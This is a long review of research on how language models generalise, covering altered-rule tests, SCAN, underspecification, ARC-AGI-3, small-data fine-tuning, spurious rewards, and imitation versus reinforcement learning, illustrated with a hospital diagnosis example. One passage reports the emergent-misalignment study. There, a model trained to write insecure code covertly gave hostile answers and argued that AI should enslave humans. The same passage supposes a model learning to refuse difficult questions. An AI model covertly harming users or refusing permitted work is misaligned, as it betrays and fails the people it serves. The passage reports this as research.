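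The version of GPT-4 available in early 2023, reasoning step by step, got 98.2% of sums right in base ten but 38.6% in base nine. One has to rule out two other explanations before attributing the gap to memorisation.

The model may have misread the instructions. Wu and colleagues checked this by asking it to name the next whole number, a much simpler task that still depends on the altered rule. In base nine, for example, 20 follows 18. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misreading can explain only part of the fall.

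The altered task may also be harder. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and base eleven needs an extra digit symbol, so nobody can match the difficulty exactly. But difficulty doesn't explain the pattern across bases, because GPT-4's accuracy followed how common a base is more closely than how similar it is to base ten. It scored 74.0% in base sixteen, which needs six extra symbols but is common in computing, and 56.5% in base eleven, which needs only one but is rare.

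Chess gave a similar result. Under the normal rules, GPT-4 was 87.8% accurate at judging whether an opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It still named the new starting squares correctly every time.

The base-nine score was still far above chance, and it rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting are ends of a continuum. They also suspect that people with little time would do worse under unfamiliar rules. Giving people the same altered test would show how much of a drop in score comes from the task itself.

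A more recent test of this kind is the black-hole problem in TheoPhysEval, which moved a published calculation from five dimensions to four.

### Longer cases

Mirzadeh and colleagues made maths word problems longer by adding conditions. For example, if a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, an hour-long call costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and if bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it costs $18. With two added conditions, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. The accuracy of o1-preview did not fall, and it scored 94.0% with two added conditions.

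Longer cases give even a sound method more chances to go wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all the steps right in 77% of five-step cases and 66% of eight-step cases. Only a steeper fall than this suggests a shortcut. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that many models' accuracy fell faster with each added condition, but they note that a condition doesn't always add exactly one step.

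### New combinations of known parts

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) designed the best-known test of whether a network can combine what it has learned. Their SCAN dataset contains 20,910 commands in simple English, each with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. They divided these commands into training and test sets in several ways and trained small networks from scratch.

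| Commands in the test set | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 or more actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone and all other verbs in full | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone and all other verbs in full | 1.2% |

A network that had learned what "twice" means from "walk twice" and "run twice" should have been able to carry out "jump twice". The networks couldn't, and the random test did not reveal this failure. "Turn left" was easier because the left-turn action also occurred in other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had examples of how to use it in a sequence.

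Lake and Baroni admit that the "jump" test may be too opaque, since nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added some commands that combine "jump" with other words to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 of these commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could generalise, but they needed many more examples than a person who had understood the rule would need.

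A direct reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake, Baroni and a colleague then criticised their own design. When they tried new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", the networks again failed to combine them systematically. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported much better results from a network that processed word order and word meaning separately.

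In the hospital example, the equivalent of "jump twice" is a patient who lacks both iron and B12, but a pretrained model may have learned that combination from textbooks. A better test would combine the labels with something that isn't in the pretraining text, such as the hospital's own ferritin limit of 30. A patient with a ferritin of 22 and a B12 of 120 counts as having both deficiencies only under that limit. If no training record shows both deficiencies, the model has to apply the local limit and the B12 rule together to label this patient correctly.

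A model that passes one test of new combinations may fail another. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four small models on 196 single-digit sums and differences, and held out the four that involve both 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, got all four right in every attempt, while the three larger ones always failed. But when the numbers went up to 19, the smallest model got none of the additions right and only 4.75% of the subtractions. This test also changed the format, since the training questions contained only single-digit numbers. Barron and White still conclude that the model had not learned a general procedure for arithmetic.

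### Equal scores, different models

A held-out test on the three familiar groups of patients gives the hospital no reason to prefer the combined rules to the cell-size rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. These models may behave very differently on other data. The random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, can affect which model a developer gets.

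In one experiment, 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones, so choosing the model that did best on the ordinary test would not have found the most robust one.

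Pretraining did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues took a model pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it ten times to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values of fine-tuning. They then tested all ten versions on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test, even after allowing for the smaller number of images from the new camera. Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one.

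Some shortcuts come from patterns that the training and test data share. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink also predicts the diagnosis in a held-out test from the same clinics, so using it raises the test score, and models trained with different seeds would probably all learn to use it. Removing the ink from the test images would reveal that a model relies on it.

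The hospital can look for underspecification without new labels by fine-tuning its model ten times on the same 200 records with different seeds, then running all ten versions on edited records or on patients from another laboratory. In the experiment with 50 classifiers, pairs of models disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of photographs that showed objects in unusual positions and settings. Frequent disagreement on the hospital's edited records would mean that the labels do not determine how the model treats such patients. Agreement would not show that the model is free of shortcuts, for the same reason as with models trained on separate halves of the data.

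### How different is "out of distribution"?

An out-of-distribution test uses cases from a different source, time, form or difficulty than the training cases. Many such tests are easy, despite the name. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined more than 700 out-of-distribution tests. In a typical test, they removed every compound containing a certain element, trained a model on the rest, and had it predict the energy released or absorbed when the removed compounds form.

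In one database, the best model reached an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85% of the elements left out of training, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. Both represented elements by properties such as their position in the periodic table, so an omitted element was often close to others in the training data. Even with only about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, the simpler method predicted compounds of an omitted metal almost as well as it predicted randomly held-out compounds.

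Li and colleagues then measured how densely the training cases surrounded each test case in the model's internal representation. When they omitted magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well. When they omitted oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside those regions, and the R² for these was close to zero. Of the compounds with five or more elements, 92% lay in well-covered regions, although other researchers had presented success on them as a sign of emerging ability.

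Larger training sets steadily reduced the error on tests inside the covered regions. But for hydrogen compounds, which mostly lay outside those regions, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million structures raised the error about fivefold. More labels for familiar cases may therefore do little to improve a model on truly unfamiliar ones, or may even make it worse on them.

It is difficult to measure how unfamiliar a case is. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods*, a study of organic liquids, warns that a few highly variable measurements can dominate a distance between molecules, as B12 did in the hospital's nearest-match rule. Checking one measurement at a time is no better, because it misses unusual combinations. The patient with a cell volume of 90, a ferritin of 8 and a B12 of 120 has values that each occur in the training records, but never all together.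 If the model was pretrained, a case far from the 200 labelled ones may still be close to something in the pretraining text.

Chemists disagree on how far one such test can replace another. Models in *ChemTorch*, a software package for predicting the properties of reactions, ranked in the same order on several out-of-distribution tests. But *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) found that good performance on ordinary tests does not always carry over to out-of-distribution data, and recommends matching the test to the intended use. If a hospital plans to share its model with a clinic that uses another laboratory, it should test the model on that laboratory's records, even if a different test looks harder.

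### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent test of whether models can cope with unfamiliar rules, using turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and observing their effects, and then plan. People could solve every game. When the test launched, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

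ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model keeps, while the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

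TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with OpenAI's previous model is 62.7% against 7.8%, both with the standard harness. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% shows that many of the failures came from limits on what the model could carry forward rather than an inability to work out the rules. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the adapter. Failures on other altered tests may also reflect the test conditions.

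The games also have human results for comparison, which most altered tests lack. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

The result is strong evidence that a leading model can infer new rules from its own observations and act on them. It is hard to reconcile with the view, common in 2023 and 2024, that language models can only match new questions to familiar ones. Practice may have helped somewhat, since part of the test is public and a developer could train on similar games. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

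But success in the games does not show what a model learns from 200 labels. A model that is excellent at unfamiliar games could still pick up the cell-size rule during fine-tuning. A game responds to every move, so a wrong guess about the rules soon fails. The cell-size rule fits all 200 of the hospital's records, and the model has no way to get another patient's record to test it. The model also works out a game's rules while playing, whereas fine-tuning changes its parameters to fit the labels.

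The hospital therefore has to test the fine-tuned model itself, and it should also test the original pretrained model on the same edited records. If the fine-tuned model drops its diagnosis of iron deficiency when the cell volume changes from 73 to 90 but the original keeps it, fine-tuning introduced the shortcut. If both drop it, the pretrained model may already have had the shortcut, and the 200 labels did not correct it.

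## Do a few expert examples teach something new or draw out what the model already knew?

A few expert examples mostly draw out what the model already knew. In several experiments, models trained on wrong labels or random rewards still gained most of the improvement that correct feedback brings. Correct feedback can add to this, especially by getting a model to combine skills it had used only separately, but researchers need careful controls to show that it did.

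Suppose the hospital's fine-tuned model diagnoses 88% of new patients correctly. If the original pretrained model would have got 85% right with clear instructions, the 200 labels added only 3 percentage points, and the score is mainly evidence about pretraining. The score also doesn't show which kinds of cases the pretraining text doesn't cover.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) makes the best-known case that small training sets mostly shape a model's style. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, 750 of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

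Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" to explain this: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. One of their smaller experiments fits this well. LIMA could hold a conversation although none of its 1,000 training examples was a conversation, and adding 30 example conversations, which contain very little knowledge, made it much better at this.

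However, crowd workers' preferences depend partly on style, so this kind of test favours a model trained on style. The study also did not compare LIMA with the original model given a good prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the people who wrote 200 of the training prompts were in contact with those who wrote 230 of the test prompts.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned a smaller model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The model did far better on the task after training on the task examples, so learning a general conversational style was not enough. But pretraining text contains plenty of school mathematics, so the task examples may only have shown the model which of its abilities to use.

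A model can also memorise its examples while drawing on pretraining. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions. Its training error dropped abruptly at the start of each new pass through the data, as if it had memorised questions after seeing them once. It became overconfident on new questions, but its accuracy on them kept rising. Howard and Whitaker suggest that pretraining had already given the model most of the abilities it needed, so small changes to its parameters were enough.

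### One training problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train a small mathematical model from Alibaba's open Qwen family on a single geometry problem. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a public test of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

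Training on just one other problem from the set worked about as well. The problem is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset's label is 12.8. Before any training, the model already answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts, so it had little to learn from this problem. Training on it still improved the model's performance in every area of mathematics in the test.

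Wang and colleagues then changed the label and parts of the training method:

| Training on the sail problem | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Dataset's label, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| More accurate label, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong label that the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong label that the model would hardly ever give, 929725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, only encouragement of varied output | 63.4% |

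Training with the dataset's label raised accuracy by 38.8 points, and training without any reward raised it by 27.4. Correctness did matter, since rewarding the wrong answer, 4, gave a worse result than rewarding nothing. All the trained scores are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues reported the score of the best version of the model on each test.

Part of the gain came from fixing the format. On one test problem, the original model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. A model that learns to finish its answers will score much higher without knowing any more mathematics. The gain was much smaller in a second model family. Meta's Llama 3.2 rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem, although training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%.

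### Random and wrong rewards

If training mainly draws out existing abilities, it might work even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a larger Qwen mathematics model. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points. Rewarding attempts at random raised it by 21.4 points, rewarding a particular wrong answer by 24.1, and rewarding the right format by 13.8.

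Random rewards tend to strengthen whatever a model was already likely to do, because of a detail of the training method, GRPO. This method samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. To keep training stable, it limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of the old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.5, for which the limits are 0.4 and 0.6 and random rewards have almost no net effect. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never takes effect, and random rewards raise the token's probability on average.

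Researchers disagree about what Qwen was already likely to do. *Spurious Rewards* points to Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which it learned in pretraining and which helps with mathematics. Wu and colleagues argue that the model had memorised the test's answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Neither model did this for any problem on a newer test.

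They then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on 700 of each kind. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards did not reliably improve its performance, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it.

This is good evidence that contamination explains part of the gains on MATH-500, but the new problems also differed in other ways. They involved long decimal calculations, and the reward depended on how close an answer was to the right number instead of whether it was right or wrong. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have made a cleaner comparison.

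Wu and colleagues also found that the original Qwen model scored much lower when questions came in the official chat template, a set of markers that lays out text as a conversation. This is a simpler cause of the apparent gain from training, much of which only brought the model back to the score it could get without the template.

Neither the code habit nor contamination explains every case. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama also benefited from flawed rewards on two types of logic task, although it almost never reasoned in code. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on each update. It also cites an argument that the bias from those limits is too small to matter.

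### What later experiments add

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) experimented on OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish versions from many stages of training. On newly generated problems, early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved, but only with correct rewards. After the developers had added a stage of training on selected, task-focused data, random rewards could also produce large gains. Stored answers can't explain those gains because the problems were new, though the added stage may have included similar ones.

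In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and rewarded the answers at random. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the ability must have been in the model already.

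Those peaks are the best of 32 training runs, though. In a related experiment, one version of OLMo reached 80.0% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Picking the best run also requires a test with correct answers, information the random rewards did not provide. A hospital could not rely on this method to train a model.

The experiments also showed that a model's score before training can be a poor guide to what training will draw out. Two versions of OLMo started at 3.5% accuracy. With the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

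Researchers who doubt that reinforcement learning creates new abilities often compare models over many attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training might raise its success rate per attempt to 90%. That would look like a new ability, but training may only have made the model more reliable at something it could already do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which trained models did better than the original models with few attempts but often did worse with many.

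By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new combined abilities by getting better at the separate steps. Solving a five-step problem requires getting every step right, so raising accuracy per step from 60% to 95% raises the success rate from 8% to 77%. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clear by the end. This suggests new behaviour, but the model may have had the ability earlier without using it on the problems tested.

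*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on what the model could do before training. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning improved only models that sometimes reached a complete solution. If a model never reached one, training it on examples of how to combine the steps could make complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

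The mathematics of GRPO makes this unsurprising. The method learns from differences between a model's attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, a success rate of p and G attempts, the probability of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Bansal and colleagues calculate that a model that makes attempts in groups of eight and succeeds 10% of the time will learn nothing from 43% of the groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure is over 99%. If the hospital's model never diagnoses a combined deficiency, a few complete examples from the haematologist may therefore teach it more than any number of rewards.

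### Controls that separate teaching from elicitation

Five controls help to show how much a set of labels taught:

| Control | What the hospital would do | What it would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompting | Give the original model clear instructions and a few worked cases | How much ability was available without training |
| Shuffled labels | Fine-tune a copy on the same records with the diagnoses reassigned at random | How much of the gain comes from learning the format and how common each diagnosis is |
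| A rule absent from pretraining | Test patients who fall between the textbook ferritin limit and the hospital's own | Whether the labels taught something the textbooks don't contain |
| A second model family | Repeat the training with another developer's model | Whether the result depends on one model's pretraining |
| A later test | Use records written after the model's training ended | Whether stored test answers could explain the score |

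Prompting is the easiest control to run. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat good prompting before anyone credits it with improving a model's reasoning.

Shuffled labels need more care because training on them can make a model worse. Suppose the hospital's model scores 88% when fine-tuned on correct labels and 79% when fine-tuned on shuffled ones, while the original model scores 85% with a good prompt. The two fine-tuned models differ by 9 points, but 6 of those come from the damage done by the wrong labels, so the hospital also needs to compare against the prompted model.

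Examples most clearly teach something new when the model learns a rule that was absent from its pretraining, but it's hard to be sure that a rule was absent. The pretraining data might have included another hospital's guidelines with a ferritin limit of 30, for example. Using an invented rule avoids this problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) goes further by controlling the pretraining, so the researchers know what the model started with. This is practical for experiments on small models, but not for a hospital that downloads a large one.

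Testing the model on next month's patients rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the expert labels taught the model anything new. The original model, which was never trained on those labels, may also do well on these patients.

### Training on experts' criteria

Three recent studies tested ways to use scarce feedback more efficiently in reinforcement learning. All report gains, but none used enough of these controls to show that the feedback taught the model something new.

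Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 prompts with many simultaneous requirements, such as scheduling tasks. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt, and another language model checked every attempt against them. The share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its score on AdvancedIF, a test that researchers at Meta wrote independently, rose from 28.2% to 36.6%.

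The independent test makes it unlikely that the model had only adapted to one set of criteria. Some of the largest gains came in long conversations, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill in both settings, but they did not test this. A model that already had the skill and used it inconsistently would show the same pattern.

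The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-made training data and so has an interest in the result. They ran the training once, on one model, and did not compare it with better prompting or random rewards. The missing comparison with random rewards matters more because they used a Qwen model, and related models responded strongly to random rewards. They could have run a simple control by scoring each attempt against the criteria for a different prompt.

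In a smaller experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Autorubric*) trained a similar Qwen model on 321 prompts from AdvancedIF and kept 81 for validation. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. Memorisation alone would not explain the fall, since a model that only memorised its training prompts should keep improving on them.

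The validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to choose that checkpoint and to measure its gain, which biases the result upwards. When a different model judged newly generated answers, the gain shrank to 0.023, small enough to be due to chance.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why a prompting control matters. A small Llama model wrote reviews of ten scientific papers. Another model then rewrote the Llama model's one-line instructions using the criteria its reviews had failed, and the Llama model's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85 without any change to its parameters.

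*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training models when only some questions have known answers. It trains a small network on these labelled questions and uses it to predict rewards for similar unlabelled ones. With 20% of the labels, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 97.3% of the average score it got with all of them.

That percentage overstates the method's benefit. Training on only the labelled 20% of questions gave an average score of 75.7, compared with 77.0 for MemReward and 79.1 for training with all the labels. MemReward therefore closed about 39% of the gap between using 20% of the labels and using all of them, and 69% on a model half the size. The gains held up over six training runs and also appeared in Llama models. However, the main comparison leaves out the original model, so it doesn't show how much the first 20% of the labels contributed. Most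 of the rewards came from automatic checks of mathematics, code and multiple-choice answers, and Luo and colleagues leave expert-graded proofs to future work.

### When a few examples change too much

Training that draws on existing abilities can also affect behaviour beyond the training examples. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining a model on one problem raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16, but its success on related problems fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23.

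The best-known case of examples generalising too widely is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans.

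The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, so the code alone was not the cause. The first model's examples implied that the assistant was willing to harm the user without saying so, and the model seems to have generalised from that. The examples contained no views about AI and humanity, so the views it expressed must have come from pretraining.

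The effect was much weaker with 500 different examples than with 6,000, and a haematologist's honest diagnoses are very unlike code with hidden flaws. But a narrow set of labels can still teach a model something unintended. If the haematologist wrote "refer to a specialist" on every difficult case, the model might start refusing to answer difficult questions about other diseases. The hospital should check for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original on questions outside the labelled task.

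## Does imitating expert answers memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

Reinforcement learning generalised much better than imitation in the best-known comparison, but imitation can also generalise. Later experiments closed most of the gap by training the imitating models on more varied instructions, worked reasoning and many more answers per question. Other models wrote most of those answers, to problems that a program can check, and experts could not supply as many.

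### Cards and city streets

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT is supervised fine-tuning (imitation) and RL is reinforcement learning. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with a changed rule stated in the prompt.

In the first task, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, a correct answer under the training rule is 3 × (10 − 4 + 2). Under the test rule, the king is worth 13, so the model needs a different answer, such as 13 + 4 × 2 + 3.

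In the second task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The figures for this task are the share of individual moves that were correct. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computing.

| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
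|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets, shown as photographs | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The evidence that imitation made the model worse is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning generalised. When the rules of the card task changed, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by only 3 or 4 percentage points, and the model still failed at least 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped more when only the pictures changed. Training with it on black cards raised the model's success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while imitation lowered it to 13.7%.

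Reinforcement learning also needed imitation first. Without it, the original model wrote long, rambling responses that the checking program could not score, and every run failed. But with too much imitation, the model overfitted to the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

"Memorizes" is a loose description of these failures. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but they test whether a model follows a new rule. A model could fail that test without having stored a single hand of cards, just as the cell-size rule fails on some patients without storing any records. The failure looks more like a shortcut, in which the model does not use the stated rule because that rule never changed in training.

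Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning has the same advantage on other tasks. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closely reproduced earlier results on robot control, in which robots succeeded in unfamiliar settings about 75% of the time with reinforcement learning and 55% with imitation. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning was consistently better for legal translation, and cites an 8-point advantage on unfamiliar medical questions.

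### Why imitation might tie a model to wording

The two methods optimise different quantities. For a question x and a given answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, imitation minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This sum is small only if the model gives a high probability to every token of that particular answer. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected reward over all the answers the model might give:

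Σ_y p(y | x) · r(x, y)

Suppose the haematologist writes "sideropenic anaemia", an older name for iron deficiency anaemia. The model gives this name a probability of 1% and the modern name 90%. Under imitation, the error is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so training pushes the model strongly towards the older name even though its diagnosis was already right. If the reward accepts both names, the model already earns the reward 91% of the time, so reinforcement learning changes it little.

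*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) cites an analysis in which training on answers unlike the model's own produces large, unstable updates that encourage overfitting. To address this, the paper brings the given answers closer to the model's own before ordinary imitation begins. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also keeps models from copying combinations that are frequent in the training data.

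Reinforcement learning may also generalise better because of which examples it learns from. GRPO learns only from questions on which the model's attempts get different rewards, so it concentrates on those of medium difficulty. Imitation uses every example, including those far too hard for the model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) therefore proposes filtering the examples before imitation. If the choice of data causes much of the gap in generalisation, filtering should narrow it without reinforcement learning.

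### Instructions that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on 3,981 Sokoban positions with the correct next move, all from six-by-six grids with one box. The commands in training were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4, success fell to zero for both models, from 98% for Qwen and 92% for Llama.

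Lin and colleagues call their explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis. If the instructions are identical in every training example, a model can ignore them and still give the right answers in training, so it can learn to map the position directly to the old command. Early in training, the models still used the new names when asked to, but they stopped as training went on.

To test the hypothesis, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment" that shows the new instructions but scores answers by the old ones. A model succeeds there only if it uses the old commands it has stored instead of following the prompt. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, so both could still solve the puzzles but had ignored the new names. Llama did the same in the card game, scoring 68%. But Qwen scored 1% in the card game's fake environment and about 24% under new card values, so a frozen prompt can't explain its failures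 in that game.

The hospital could copy this test. If every training prompt stated a ferritin limit of 30, the hospital could change the limit to 15 and check the model's diagnoses for patients with ferritin between 15 and 30. A model that still diagnosed iron deficiency in these patients would have memorised the old limit.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues gave the Sokoban commands new random names in every training example and varied the values of the jacks, queens and kings in the card game. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the answers. The table shows Qwen's success rates.

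| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Commands renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake environment | Cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% | 6% |
| Varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% | 86% |
| Both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% | 80% |

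Varied instructions solved the problem of renamed commands but did not help with harder puzzles. They also barely helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, because it requires arithmetic with 11, 12 and 13, and no number above 10 had appeared in training. Worked reasoning did improve performance on that rule.

However, the worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, rather than from people. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on each task with reinforcement learning, sampled 16 solutions per question and kept the correct ones. The best imitation-trained models therefore learned from the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning runs they were compared with may also have been weak, since Llama reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban. With five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning still gave Llama the better result,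 37% against 23% for imitation.

Lin and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the model's parameters, because some researchers attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to its staying close to the original model. This worked less well than varying the instructions. The strongest penalty raised Llama's success with numbered commands from zero to 62%, but its score on the ordinary card task fell from 71% to 15%.

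### Training time, solutions and model size

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that the same kind of imitation can look like a failure or a success depending on when researchers test the model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, which fits the usual view of imitation.

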